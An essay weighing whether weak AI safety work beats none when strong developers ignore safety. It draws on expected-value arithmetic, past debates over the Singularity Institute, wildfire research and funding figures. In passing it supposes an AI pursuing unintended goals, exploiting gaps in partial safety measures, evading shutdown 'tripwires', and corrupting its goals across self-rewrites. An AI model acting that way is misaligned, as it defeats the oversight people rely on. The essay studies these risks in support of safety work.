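# Is weak AI safety work better than none when capable developers ignore safety?

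## What does it mean for weak safety work to be worth doing?

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues aims nobody wanted it to have. Suppose a large company with excellent engineers is building a very powerful AI and ignores safety. Six people outside the company, with average ability and a small budget, are trying to work out how to make such a system safe. Is the world better off for having them, even though they will probably fail?

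The company in this example is an indifferent developer, which gives safety no weight but does not want a catastrophe. An indifferent developer might adopt a safety method that was cheap and ready to use, whereas a hostile developer, which opposes safety measures or intends harmful use, would refuse it. The six people produce weak safety work, which is sincerely meant to make AI safer but has a low chance of success or a small effect because they lack skill, resources or understanding. They most likely work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The company works on capabilities, meaning what the system can do, whatever its aims.

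People usually judge weak safety work by its expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a catastrophe would destroy 100 units of value and has a 20% chance of happening, and nothing else is at stake, the expected loss is 20 units. Judging the work also requires a baseline, which is what would have happened if the group had not done it. The marginal effect of one added piece of work is the difference it makes compared with that baseline.

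### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who defends the six people might be claiming any of the following:

- The group does less harm than the indifferent developer.
- Adding the group's work to the world lowers the expected harm.
- The work is the best use of the group's people and money.

An example with invented numbers shows how these come apart. A catastrophe again costs 100 units.

| What exists | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss |
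|---|---|---|
| Neither the company nor the group | 5% | 5 |
| The company alone | 20% | 20 |
| The company, and a group whose safety test is flawed | 21% | 21 |
| The company, and a group whose method helps a little | 19.9% | 19.9 |
| The company, and the same people and money on a better project | 19% | 19 |

The company adds 15 percentage points of risk. Suppose the group publishes a safety test that misses the dangerous behaviour, and a regulator who would have delayed the company's release allows it because the system passed. This raises the risk from 20% to 21%. The group is far less harmful than the company, but the world would still be better off without the group.

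If the group's method helps a little instead, the risk falls to 19.9% and the work does lower expected harm. But the same six people could have brought it down to 19% by joining a better project. Their work is good for the world and a poor use of their time. (Economists call the value of the best option passed up the opportunity cost.)

If the money can be left unspent, then the best use of it cannot be one that raises expected harm. But a use that doesn't raise expected harm may still not be the best one, and we can't infer the group's effect from how badly the company behaves.

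### What makes the work weak

Safety work can be weak in several ways, and only some of them make it unclear whether the work lowers or raises expected harm.

Safety work can be weak because it is unlikely to succeed or because its effect would be small. If a group has a 1% chance of finding a method that cuts the risk from 20% to 10%, its work lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point on average. That is not much, but any chance of success gives a benefit above zero, provided that a failed attempt changes nothing. A method that is certain to work but lowers the risk by only a tenth of a point has the same expected benefit. In both cases, the only possible objection is that the people and money would do more good elsewhere.

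The proviso about failure matters a lot, though. Suppose the group has a 4% chance of lowering the risk by 5 points and a 1% chance of raising it by 30 points, and otherwise changes nothing. Success is four times as likely as disaster, but the work still raises the risk by 0.1 points on average, because the expected reduction is 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 points and the expected increase is 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 points. A wrong target, careless execution and false confidence can each cause this kind of harm.

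Work on the wrong target usually does nothing, because it solves a problem that real systems do not have. It becomes harmful if it leads other people towards something more dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this charge against the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* in 2012. SIAI, a small charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to develop a theory of "Friendly" AI, meaning a vastly intelligent system whose goals fit reasonably well with what humans want. Karnofsky believed that SIAI was steering people towards building agents, and he thought tools were much safer. A tool such as Google Maps works out a route and leaves the driver to decide whether to take it, while an agent would work out the best action and carry it out.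 One commenter replied that the mathematics of a safe tool is not much easier than that of a safe agent. Even on Karnofsky's view, SIAI could do this harm only if people followed its lead, and he thought its work was far more likely to have no effect.

Careless execution includes leaking results, letting experiments get out of hand and, more ordinarily, putting off people whose help the cause needs. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), Jonah S., a graduate student in pure mathematics, argued that SIAI was putting such people off. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a comparably final disaster. Most of the clever people he knew who had heard of Eliezer Yudkowsky, SIAI's best-known researcher, did not find Yudkowsky's claims credible, and Jonah S. believed this had made them less willing to think about existential risk at all. He concluded that donations to SIAI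 had a negative expected impact. His evidence came from people he knew, and he reported that Carl Shulman, another LessWrong contributor, thought the net effect was positive. In 2014 he added that his picture of SIAI had been somewhat unrepresentative and that his concerns, though legitimate, mattered less than he had thought.

False confidence is the most worrying of these, because greater skill does not reliably cure it. Karnofsky imagined that SIAI had built a Friendly AI and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked a formal argument for its safety. He still put the chance of disaster on switching it on at more than 90%, though he admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. To illustrate the risk, he quoted Wei Dai, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, who compared the task with cryptography, where proofs of security still turn out to be wrong,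 or to rest on a wrong definition of security, after decades of practice. Another commenter, in *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?*, doubted that even a world-class team trying to build a Friendly AI would do more good than harm. The commenter worried that SIAI, once it had money and talent, would press ahead without weighing the costs or reconsidering as new information came in.

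An AI whose goals are nearly right is a further case, and Fox, Sotala and Yudkowsky argued over it in 2013.

### The dispute over SIAI

Jonah S. first raised his doubts in July 2010 on LessWrong, where SIAI had many supporters, in a discussion that began with capitalism. One contributor, defending the very rich, mentioned that the investor Peter Thiel had given SIAI more than everybody else put together. Jonah S. answered that it was not clear whether funding SIAI had positive expected value. He worried that an unaccountable charity could absorb money for years and keep better organisations from getting started. His opponent replied that AI researchers were not taking the risk seriously, so it made no sense to want to remove the only people whose aim was to prevent it.

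That reply draws a conclusion about SIAI's effect from a fact about the other researchers. It shows at most that SIAI had better intentions. A third contributor pointed out that people with the right aim can still be dangerously deluded, though he did not think SIAI's staff were. But one of the defenders made the fair objection that anyone can invent an unlikely scenario in which an action backfires, and that this does little to show that the action's expected value is negative. Showing that would also require estimating how likely the bad outcome is.

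The two sides were also using different baselines. Jonah S. suggested that donors put their money in a fund and wait for an organisation that could demonstrate high accountability. His opponent called this a remarkably good suggestion but said it missed the point, since the original question was whether the money did more good with SIAI than in the hands of poor people in Africa. Jonah S. was asking about the best use of the money, while his opponent was asking only whether SIAI did more good than one particular alternative. By August Jonah S. had separated the questions himself. He argued that even if donations to SIAI did reduce existential risk, donors would do better to withhold them and promise to pay once the staff took more care over claims that outsiders found incredible.

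A similar exchange took place that month in the comments on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit*, a short June 2010 blog post in which Karnofsky said that SIAI was not a strong opportunity for donors. Ian Turner asked what would follow if a charity trying to prevent the end of life caused it instead. Paul Crowley answered that a donor need not be confident of success, because it is enough that the expected reduction in risk is not negligible. The arithmetic is correct, and Jonah S. accepted it, but he insisted that one has to take special care to check that an organisation really is making a positive difference. Karnofsky's difficulty was with estimating the probability of SIAI's success, which he could not comfortably put above any particular threshold.

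Supporters of SIAI often told Karnofsky that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success would justify its work. On SIAI's side, *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* includes an estimate that an existential catastrophe would mean an expected loss of more than 10^16 human lives, even if humanity never left Earth. Figures like this can make a very small reduction in risk very valuable. They also make a very small increase in risk just as harmful, so they don't answer someone who doubts whether the work reduces risk or increases it. Karnofsky rejected the argument from tiny chances and noted that SIAI's most prominent people did too.

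Karnofsky had put the issue more simply in a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported SIAI, which GiveWell (2011) published. Tallinn compared humanity's position to having a terminal disease. Even if it was not the ideal time to build tools against the danger, he said, doing nothing was much worse. Karnofsky replied that the question was whether this team was capable of building them at this time. SIAI was small. In an interview with GiveWell (2011), it listed four full-time employees, on salaries from about $36,000 to about $80,000.

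In the 2012 post, Karnofsky concluded that withholding money from SIAI was probably better for SIAI's own mission than donating, partly because he believed that its approach, if it had any effect, would raise the risk of extinction. He also thought poorly of the organisation's competence, and mentioned that it had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,080. But he argued that losing support gives a charity reason to improve, and that this alone was enough to justify withholding money. Like Jonah S., he recommended a fund for donors who were set on the cause, and he rejected the idea that being the only organisation in a field is a good reason to support it. His judgement was about additional donations, and he found the case for SIAI having some money stronger than the case for its having as much as it did.

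Luke Muehlhauser, SIAI's new executive director, read a draft and broadly agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or ones that SIAI had never clearly answered in writing. He and Yudkowsky then disagreed in public about what the donations had achieved. Yudkowsky said that SIAI's recent improvements could not have happened without more funding than in earlier years. Muehlhauser doubted this because many of the changes had cost very little. When he took over, he telephoned SIAI's advisers, and most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. Yudkowsky clarified that he had been unable to run the organisation himself, the people he hoped would run it had not succeeded either, and only the money had kept it going long enough to hire Muehlhauser. If he was right, donations can keep a weak group going until it improves, a benefit that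 a donor who looks only at its present output will miss. But the same donations would also have kept SIAI going if nobody like Muehlhauser had turned up.

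## What does the comparison between firefighting and arson assume?

A natural defence of weak safety work compares it with clumsy firefighting. A neighbour is throwing buckets of water at a burning house, but most of the water lands on the lawn. Meanwhile, an arsonist who knows how buildings burn is spreading the fire from room to room. The arsonist is far more skilled than the neighbour, but that skill makes the fire worse.

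The comparison assumes that people's aims determine whether they make the fire smaller or larger, and that their skill determines only by how much. Suppose a trained firefighter puts out ten square metres of fire a minute, the neighbour puts out one, and the arsonist sets another ten alight. Training would make the neighbour more useful and the arsonist more destructive, but even with no skill the neighbour would do no harm. If AI safety works the same way, the six people with a small budget do a little good. The company's excellent engineers make its indifference more dangerous, because a more capable system can cause more damage when it goes wrong.

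The comparison is partly right. The neighbour shouldn't put down the bucket just because the house will probably burn anyway, and skill at building powerful systems doesn't make up for ignoring whether they are safe. But being better than an arsonist is a very low standard. A neighbour who accidentally made the fire slightly bigger would meet it, even though doing nothing would have been better.

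### What has to be true of the fire

The neighbour helps only if water is the right thing to throw, and on a pan of burning oil it isn't. Water is denser than oil, and the burning oil is far hotter than water's boiling point, so the water sinks, turns to steam almost at once and sprays burning oil around the kitchen. A neighbour with good aim does more damage than one who misses. The right response is to put a lid on the pan, which takes almost no skill but requires knowing what is burning.

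With AI, people may have to choose their method before they know what kind of system they will face. In a 2011 phone conversation, paraphrased in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Tallinn said he wanted SIAI to develop tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it began to behave abnormally. Karnofsky answered that this was a bit like trying to design Facebook before anyone was using the internet, or even before the computer existed. A tool designed so early will more often be useless than harmful, but it could do harm if people later rely on it for a system it doesn't suit.

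The comparison also assumes that partial work helps, since each bucket of water can save part of a burning house. Some safety measures may not work this way. A method that covers most of an AI system's dangerous behaviour might achieve little if the system can find the part it misses, just as locking the front door achieves little against a burglar who can see that the back door is open. Work on such a measure doesn't help until the measure is complete, although that doesn't mean the work does harm.

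The comparison assumes that developers, like a fire, won't take more risks because someone is trying to help. But they may release a riskier system because safety work has made it seem safer, much as a rock climber with chalk on her hands may climb to a height from which a fall would kill her.

The comparison also assumes that safety work doesn't itself add risk. Safety research can make AI systems more capable or easier to sell, which is known as capability spillover, so even researchers who sincerely want to reduce risk may add more than they remove.

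Finally, the comparison assumes that the neighbour doesn't keep a better fire brigade away. The neighbour could do so by parking across the road, or by being seen with a bucket, if everyone else then assumed that help had already come. Jonah S. had a similar worry about SIAI and the organisations that might have taken its place. Tallinn knew of only two to five safety-conscious research groups, depending on how one counted, and thought this shortage was a reason to want more. When there are so few groups, a weak one has less good work to displace, but outsiders may more easily mistake it for the whole field.

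### Developers are not arsonists

Few AI developers want a catastrophe, whereas an arsonist wants a fire. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI executives and researchers increasingly believe that they cannot safely slow the race on their own, and they are urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that racing forward at all costs seems "absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". Statements like this make arson a poor description of what the companies are doing, but they don't show that the companies are careful. An executive can sincerely want a rule that binds everybody and keep racing until it arrives.

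An indifferent developer is more like a factory owner who keeps drums of solvent next to a furnace because moving them would cost money than like an arsonist. An arsonist would rip out a sprinkler system, but the factory owner might well accept one that somebody else had designed and paid for, so weak safety work is more promising than the comparison with arson suggests. However, once the sprinklers are in, the factory owner may decide there is room for more solvent. Sprinklers could not have made the arsonist more reckless, because the arsonist was already trying to start the largest possible fire. A negligent developer is therefore more likely than a malicious one both to use safety work and to take extra risks because of it.

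### Evidence from wildfires

Research on wildfires shows that even skilled firefighting can have unwanted effects. Putting out a fire leaves behind vegetation that would have burned, and this fuel makes later fires harder to stop. Mark Kreider, a forest scientist, said in the University of Montana's *New UM Study Reveals Unintended Consequences of Fire Suppression* (2024) that this effect had long been known, though he and his co-authors were studying a separate one.

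Mild fires are much easier to put out than severe ones, so the fires that escape crews are mostly severe. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) call this the suppression bias in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*. According to *The fire suppression bias*, an article the researchers wrote about their work, the US Forest Service stops nearly 99% of fires before they reach 300 acres, and the other 1% account for 98% of the burned area.

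Almost every landscape has some firefighting, so the researchers had no untouched forests for comparison and used a computer model instead. They simulated 1,000 ignitions, each with its own weather, at 25 levels of dryness and under five firefighting policies. They repeated this 40 times, for a total of five million fires, then did the same with 25 levels of fuel instead of dryness. Each range covered 240 years of climate change or fuel build-up at the rates they had estimated.

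Under the maximum suppression policy, crews reached each fire an hour after it started and put out mild fires far more easily than severe ones. Under progressive suppression, they did not attack fires early, but later fought intense fires harder than mild ones. No policy worked on fires above a certain intensity.

| Result in the model | No suppression | Maximum suppression | Progressive suppression |
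|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each fire that burned at high severity, as the climate dried | Used as the baseline | More than twice the baseline | 17% below the baseline |
| Average severity on a scale from 0 to 3, as the climate dried | Used as the baseline | 0.21 higher | 0.04 lower |
| Years for the burned area to double, as the climate dried | 39 | 14 | 44 |
| Years for the burned area to double, as fuel built up | 94 | 19 | 133 |

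Unsuppressed fires would need 102 years of drying for their severity to increase by the same 0.21. Under maximum suppression, the largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the burned area, compared with 4% when nobody fought the fires.

The model doesn't show that the firefighters made things worse overall. In the model, firefighting could only shorten the distance that a fire travelled each day, and Kreider and colleagues acknowledge that suppression reduced the total area burned. Average severity rose because much of the mild burning had disappeared. If nine mild fires and one severe fire break out, and crews put out the nine mild ones, average severity rises even though the severe fire is no worse than it would have been anyway. The faster doubling was likewise growth from a smaller area. Fuel left behind by earlier firefighting could make a later fire worse than it would otherwise have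 been, but the researchers left that out of the model. They think that including it would probably have made the harmful effects of suppression look larger.

*How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* describes another simulation, of Mediterranean landscapes, in which firefighting was more effective. Strong active suppression cut the burned area by up to about 89%. A strategy that relied on favourable opportunities cut it by only about 9%, or 11% when the model included more years of adverse climate. The weaker strategy still helped, as the defender of the clumsy neighbour would expect.

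Kreider and colleagues found a bias that arises when crews put out the easy fires and leave the difficult ones. They argue that moving from maximum to moderate suppression would greatly reduce this bias, so it was greatest when firefighting was most aggressive, and incompetence wasn't the cause. A weak safety group could produce a similar pattern, since the failures it can fix will tend to be the easy ones.

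Preventing only small AI accidents could be harmful if those accidents do some good. Small wildfires clear away fuel, and small AI accidents might persuade developers and governments to take precautions. If they do, a group that prevented only the small ones could leave everybody less prepared for a large one. If small accidents teach nobody anything, preventing them is a benefit. Wildfire research can't show which is true of AI.

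### Defusing a bomb

In the 2011 conversation, Tallinn used a different image, comparing SIAI's work to trying to defuse a bomb. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and suggested that a company such as Google or Facebook might discover something that made the work irrelevant. Tallinn accepted that this could happen, but he thought there was a very real possibility that the work would matter.

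Defusing a bomb is a less comforting comparison than firefighting, because a bungled attempt can set the bomb off. Suppose that nobody can get away and that the bomb has a 20% chance of exploding if left alone. An amateur whose attempt would carry a 30% chance of an explosion should not touch it. If the bomb is certain to explode, the same amateur should try, because even a poor chance of success is better than none. The amateur should therefore try only if doing so makes an explosion less likely than leaving the bomb alone, and leaving it alone is less risky when a real bomb squad might arrive in time. Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster in double digits. That is high enough to justify a great deal of effort, but unless it is close to 100%, a bad attempt could still raise it substantially.

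An amateur also has less chance to learn from mistakes when defusing a bomb than when fighting a fire. The neighbour who sees flames leap up when water hits the oil can stop throwing water, but someone who cuts the wrong wire finds out too late. Weak safety work is less worrying where its mistakes show up early and while they are still small.

Amodei doubted that the bomb was the right image. He found SIAI's ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that he thought they most likely wouldn't apply to what happened. He said there might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what SIAI imagined, and trying to defuse it in the way SIAI had in mind might be the most likely way to set it off. Karnofsky was willing to suppose that there was a bomb, but in his version nobody present knew anything about bombs, and a bomb squad might or might not be on its way. In that position, he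 thought, people's ideas about bomb disposal wouldn't help the squad, and they should work on other important problems.

Amodei and Karnofsky raised different objections. If the possibility Amodei raised is real, the work would be worse than doing nothing, whereas Karnofsky was saying that the work was useless and its staff could do more good elsewhere. Tallinn replied that intelligence was obviously explosive, given how much human intelligence had disrupted the planet, and that the burden of proof therefore fell on those who said SIAI's activities could not be useful. His reply gives a reason to think the danger is large, but it doesn't address Amodei's doubt about which actions would reduce the danger and which would make it worse.

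### When the two sides overlap

Firefighters and arsonists are normally different people, but in AI, the people working on safety and the people building the most powerful systems are often colleagues. From outside, this can look as strange as an oil industry in which Exxon's engineers and Greenpeace's campaigners saw themselves as one community, went to the same parties, and weren't surprised when a famous climate activist left to run a coal company.

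AI has developed somewhat like this. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, was an early advocate of AI safety. OpenAI's founders warned from the start about the damage badly built AI could do. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers later left to found Anthropic, which they presented as even more safety-conscious.

Defenders of cooperation between safety advocates and AI companies can point to aviation, where it makes sense for the people who build aeroplanes to work with the people who stop them from crashing. Safety researchers inside an AI company can study its newest models, and the company is more likely to use their results. Critics reply that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligent system, so the best hope is to delay building one, and that safety advocates who found and finance AI companies are speeding it up instead. Publicly shaming the companies also has drawbacks, since it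 would mostly hurt the ones that can feel ashamed and might let rivals that care less about safety take the lead.

A safety researcher at one of these companies is hard to classify as a firefighter or an arsonist, because the same person may reduce the danger of a system and help the company build the next one sooner. Calling a weak outside group firefighters assumes that its work lowers the risk, so the comparison can't show that it does. If we already know that the work lowers the risk, the comparison explains why even a small reduction is worth having.

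## Why might even weak safety work help?

The risk that a dangerous AI system causes a catastrophe is D × F, where D is the chance that somebody deploys it and F is the chance that it fails catastrophically once deployed.

Suppose safety work lowers F by some amount d and nobody behaves differently because of it. D stays the same, so the risk falls by D × d, from D × F to D × (F − d). However small d is, the work makes the world a little safer.

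### A worked example

Suppose D is 0.5 and F is 0.4, so the risk is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, or 20%. A small group has a 5% chance of producing a usable method for making dangerous systems safer. If it succeeds, there is a 20% chance that the developer whose system creates the risk adopts the method. Adoption would cut F from 0.40 to 0.36.

Adoption would therefore lower the risk from 20% to 18%, a reduction of 0.02. The chance of adoption is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, so the expected reduction is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000.

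That amounts to saving 1.6 million lives on average if the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive. If the project cost $10 million, it would save a life for about $6.

The guesses about the project could easily be wrong, so here is what happens when they change:

| Assumptions | Expected reduction in risk |
|---|---|
| The original guesses | 1 in 5,000 |
| The chance of a usable result is 1% instead of 5% | 1 in 25,000 |
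| The developer is certain to adopt a usable method | 1 in 1,000 |
| All three guesses were three times too high | About 1 in 135,000 |

Even in the last case, the project would save about 59,000 lives on average, at about $170 each. In this example, raising uptake from 20% to 100% helps as much as raising the chance of a usable result from 5% to 25%. This suggests that a group with a mediocre method might do well to focus on making it easy to adopt.

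Many weak projects could add up to a substantial reduction in risk. If a hundred groups had the same chances as this one, succeeded or failed independently, and fixed different faults, together they would lower the risk from 20% to about 18.1% on average.

But the benefit of a single project is easy to outweigh. A 1% chance that the project raises the risk by two percentage points would cancel it, and so would a rise in D from 0.5 to 0.5005. A method helps only if it works, the developer adopts it, and it makes a difference to that particular system. Some harms require fewer conditions, since even a method that doesn't work can reassure people.

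### Bad plans and no plans

The calculation is based on the assumption that d is above zero, which may not be reasonable for a weak team. Researchers preparing for systems that don't exist yet get little feedback, and they can easily persuade themselves that a useless plan is a good one.

Safety work may also make some bad outcomes more likely. In *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, MichaelStJules (2021) asked why such work should reduce the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale more than it increases it. The work might prevent AI from wiping out humanity, but some of the futures it prevents would contain no such suffering.

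A defender of safety work can answer the general worry with an analogy to a board game. Two equally skilled teams each get an hour with the rulebook of a complicated game they have never played. One team studies the rules and works out strategies. The other throws the rulebook away and watches television. The first team gets no feedback, and some of its clever ideas may turn out to be terrible, but most people would still bet on it because it only has to do better than a team that hasn't prepared.

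It matters that the teams are equally skilled, because unprepared champions might well beat beginners who had prepared. But six people with a small budget can help without beating the company, as long as their preparation does more good than doing nothing.

Bad planning is riskier in AI than in the board game. The team that makes the plan also plays the game, so it can drop a bad strategy after a couple of turns, and if it loses, it harms nobody else. Safety researchers outside a company need somebody else to use their plan, and once they publish it, other people may keep relying on it after the researchers have changed their minds. The researchers may also have worked from the wrong assumptions, which is roughly what Amodei suspected of SIAI.

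The argument for weak safety work is most convincing when the work examines a specific mistake. Suppose a researcher considers what would happen if a programmer accidentally reversed a plus or minus sign, so that an AI pursued the opposite of what its designers wanted. (OpenAI made a mistake of this kind while training GPT-2, an early language model.) It is hard to see how the world would be safer if nobody thought about this. Publishing a method that companies might misuse is riskier, but a critic should still be able to describe a specific way it could do harm, because the general worry that anything might happen applies equally to doing nothing.

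### The difference in scale

Another argument is based on how little the world spends on AI safety. In one version, investment in AI is more than $600 billion a year, while spending on safety is less than $0.2 billion. If those figures are right, another $0.2 billion would double the safety effort but hardly change spending on building AI. It would therefore be much easier to help safety researchers catch up than to slow everybody else down.

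The safety figure is out of date. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder in the field. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The figures in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a summary of the main funders, add up to about $0.55 billion for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026, but many are estimates and the totals count some grants twice.

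Spending on AI has grown as well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts global corporate investment in AI, including acquisitions, at $582 billion in 2025, more than double the year before. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) puts the figure close to $750 billion.

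On these numbers, the four companies are spending about $400 for every dollar that philanthropists give to AI safety. The older figures implied a ratio of about 3,000 to one. Neither ratio measures effort very well, because much of the companies' spending is on data centres that serve customers, some of it has nothing to do with AI, and the philanthropic total leaves out AI companies' own safety spending. But the gap is so large that correcting for all this would probably not close it.

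The gap is also some reassurance for people who worry that safety money will end up advancing AI capabilities. If philanthropists gave another $1.8 billion and all of it went into data centres, the four companies' capital spending would rise by only about a quarter of one percent. Similarly, suppose there are ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, all equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, the capabilities workforce would grow by 10%, while safety would lose everybody. However, one unusually useful idea could speed up AI by more than its share of the budget would suggest.

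I would be more cautious about what doubling the safety effort achieves, though, since twice as much useless work is still useless.

Even useful work brings smaller returns as a field grows. If each doubling of the budget lowers the risk by the same amount, doubling from $1.8 billion costs nine times as much as doubling from $0.2 billion for the same reduction.

Campaigners could also slow AI companies down without outspending them. A law against deploying certain systems could lower D, and the cost of campaigning for one doesn't rise with the size of the data centres. In the worked example, cutting D by one percentage point lowers the risk by 0.4 points, almost as much as the 0.5 points from cutting F by the same amount. Defenders of alignment research object that such a law would have to hold in every country capable of building advanced AI, which they find very unlikely.

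### What a dollar might buy

An early LessWrong post, *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, tries to calculate how much risk one dollar could remove. Its author and others made the estimate one evening at a rationality workshop. In their model, a single researcher, chosen at random from the field, has the insight that makes advanced AI possible, and humanity survives only if that researcher takes safety seriously.

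They guessed that 100 good papers in the right journals would persuade 30% of researchers to take safety seriously, and that each paper would cost $100,000. They put the risk from AI at 10%. The whole programme would cost $10 million and lower the risk by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, or three percentage points. That is 3 in a billion for each dollar. With seven billion people alive, a dollar would save 21 lives on average. (The author wrote "a little over two", which seems to be a slip.)

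The author was suspicious of such an enormous figure, but thought the work would still be an extraordinarily good deal unless the estimate was at least a thousand times too high.

Yudkowsky objected that a researcher who cares about safety may still be unable to achieve it. A safe AI might need a completely different design from the one the researcher had discovered, and the researcher might not be good enough to produce it. At best, persuasion might make this researcher give up, and then the next person in line would build the dangerous version. He thought persuading academics mostly gained a little time. Another commenter added that competition favours reckless projects, so the first researcher to succeed would probably be less careful than one chosen at random.

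The commenter GuySrinivasan tried to quantify these problems. He divided the estimate by about 10 because someone else might have the same insight before the careful researcher could use it safely, then by about 30 because most of the persuaded researchers wouldn't be careful in the way that mattered. He guessed that 2% of them would have a 50% chance of their concern making a difference, 10% would have a 10% chance, and the rest would have about a 1% chance.

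Together these corrections make the estimate 300 times smaller. The $10 million programme would now lower the risk by 1 in 10,000 and save a life for about $14, which is still very cheap. But a different commenter asked why the original risk should be 10% rather than, say, 0.000001%. With that figure, and without GuySrinivasan's corrections, saving a life would cost about $480,000, and the commenter thought that building wells in Africa would do more good.

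These corrections shrink the benefit but can't turn it into a harm, because the model includes no way for the papers to make things worse. Other comments suggested ways they could. Bad work that gets a lot of publicity could put outsiders off, as Jonah S. feared SIAI was doing, and persuading careful teams to slow down could let unscrupulous ones finish first. After GuySrinivasan's corrections, a 1% chance of raising the risk by one percentage point would cancel the programme's benefit.

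### Benefits that don't depend on good research

Apart from its results, weak safety work might also help by drawing attention to the problem. One reply to Yudkowsky was that persuading academics might lead some of them to work on safety themselves, and that universities employ far more clever people than SIAI ever would. But a commenter on the same post worried that shouting about danger would mainly interest the military. When a government pays for safety research, it may also convince rival governments that its warnings about AI are sincere and not a trick to make them fall behind.

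Weak projects can also train people, and the field seems to be short of trained people. Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for the same funder, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars but have very few advisers to help them choose projects. A new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. The funder is hiring, so it has a reason to emphasise these shortages. But if it is right, someone who spends two years on a failed project and learns to recognise bad projects could become very useful.

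The same shortage also makes weak projects more harmful. When money was scarce, the main worry about a weak group was that it used up donations. If skilled people are now scarcer than money, a weak group does more damage by keeping a capable person away from a better project. Training is still a good reason to start on a weak project, but it does much less to justify staying for ten years.

Finally, concerned staff inside an AI company can be useful even if their research never works. Through everyday conversation, they may lead colleagues to take the risks more seriously. They can also see what the company is doing, so if it becomes reckless, they can report it or at least leave a written record of their objections. Outsiders usually can't, because they don't know what is happening. In the worked example, an employee with a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the dangerous deployment would lower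 the risk by 0.001 × 0.20 = 0.0002, the same amount as the research project.

Critics doubt that many employees would speak up, even if they were worried. Safety staff may have a largely ceremonial role, making the company look responsible without being able to keep up with what it builds. They may also keep waiting for clearer evidence of danger, or for the company's internal politics to improve, while competition makes those politics worse.

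## Is a half-solved safety problem better than an unsolved one?

The worked example assumed that a mediocre method could cut a system's chance of failing from 0.40 to 0.36. Partial progress does help with some safety problems. If a company fixes half the faults that make its AI give dangerous medical advice, fewer patients come to harm. For other problems, a partial solution is useless, like a bridge that reaches only halfway across a river. In 2013 Joshua Fox and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about which kind of problem AI safety is.

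### The argument over 40% safety

Fox and Kaj Sotala concluded that an imperfect safety measure is better than none. They preferred a 40% chance of achieving 40% safety to a 10% chance of achieving full safety. Suppose that 40% safety means a 40% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and that an AI without any working safety measure is certain to cause one. The first option then gives a 16% chance of avoiding catastrophe (0.4 × 0.4), and the second gives a 10% chance (0.1 × 1).

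Their conclusion is about whether a safety programme is better than doing nothing, but their arithmetic compares two safety programmes. To beat the ambitious programme, the modest one needs a method that is more than 25% safe when it works, because 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. The method only has to be slightly safe to beat doing nothing, as long as a failed attempt does no harm.

Yudkowsky replied that people who settle for 40% never find out that the true figure is near zero. They have a reason to stop looking for flaws once a method seems that good. For example, a locksmith content to stop 40% of burglars may never check whether every burglar in town has the same master key.

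This is a good argument against stopping early, but a weaker one against publishing an imperfect method and continuing to look for faults in it. It shows that people who settle for 40% would be slow to notice if the true figure were near zero, but not that the true figure is near zero.

Fox also raised the problem of overconfident estimates. Overconfidence can inflate the modest programme's estimate more, because its 16% comes from multiplying two guesses. If every guess is twice as high as it should be, the modest programme gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% and the ambitious one gives 5%, which puts the ambitious one ahead. But the ambitious programme's figure also assumes that success would bring full safety. If Karnofsky was right to put the chance of disaster above 90% even with a carefully checked formal argument for safety, a 10% chance of producing such an argument gives less than a 1% chance of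 a good outcome.

### A small chance of failure, repeated

Yudkowsky thought a method that looks 40% safe could be almost worthless because an advanced AI might rewrite its own program many times, and each rewrite might damage its goals. If each rewrite independently has the same probability p of damaging them, the goals survive one rewrite with probability 1 − p and n rewrites with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that they fail at some point is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

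Here is what that gives for a billion rewrites:

| Chance of failure at each rewrite | Chance of failure over a billion rewrites |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | Practically 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in a billion | About 63% |
| 1 in 10 billion | About 10% |
| 1 in 100 billion | About 1% |

In each row, the chance of failure at each rewrite is a tenth of that in the row above. Going from the first row to the second barely reduces the total risk, while going from the third to the fourth cuts it from 63% to 10%. A research group could make each rewrite a thousand times safer and still leave the AI practically certain to fail. For a 40% chance of never failing, a method would need a failure chance of slightly less than one in a billion at each rewrite, and it's hard to see how anyone could reach that by patching faults as they turn up.

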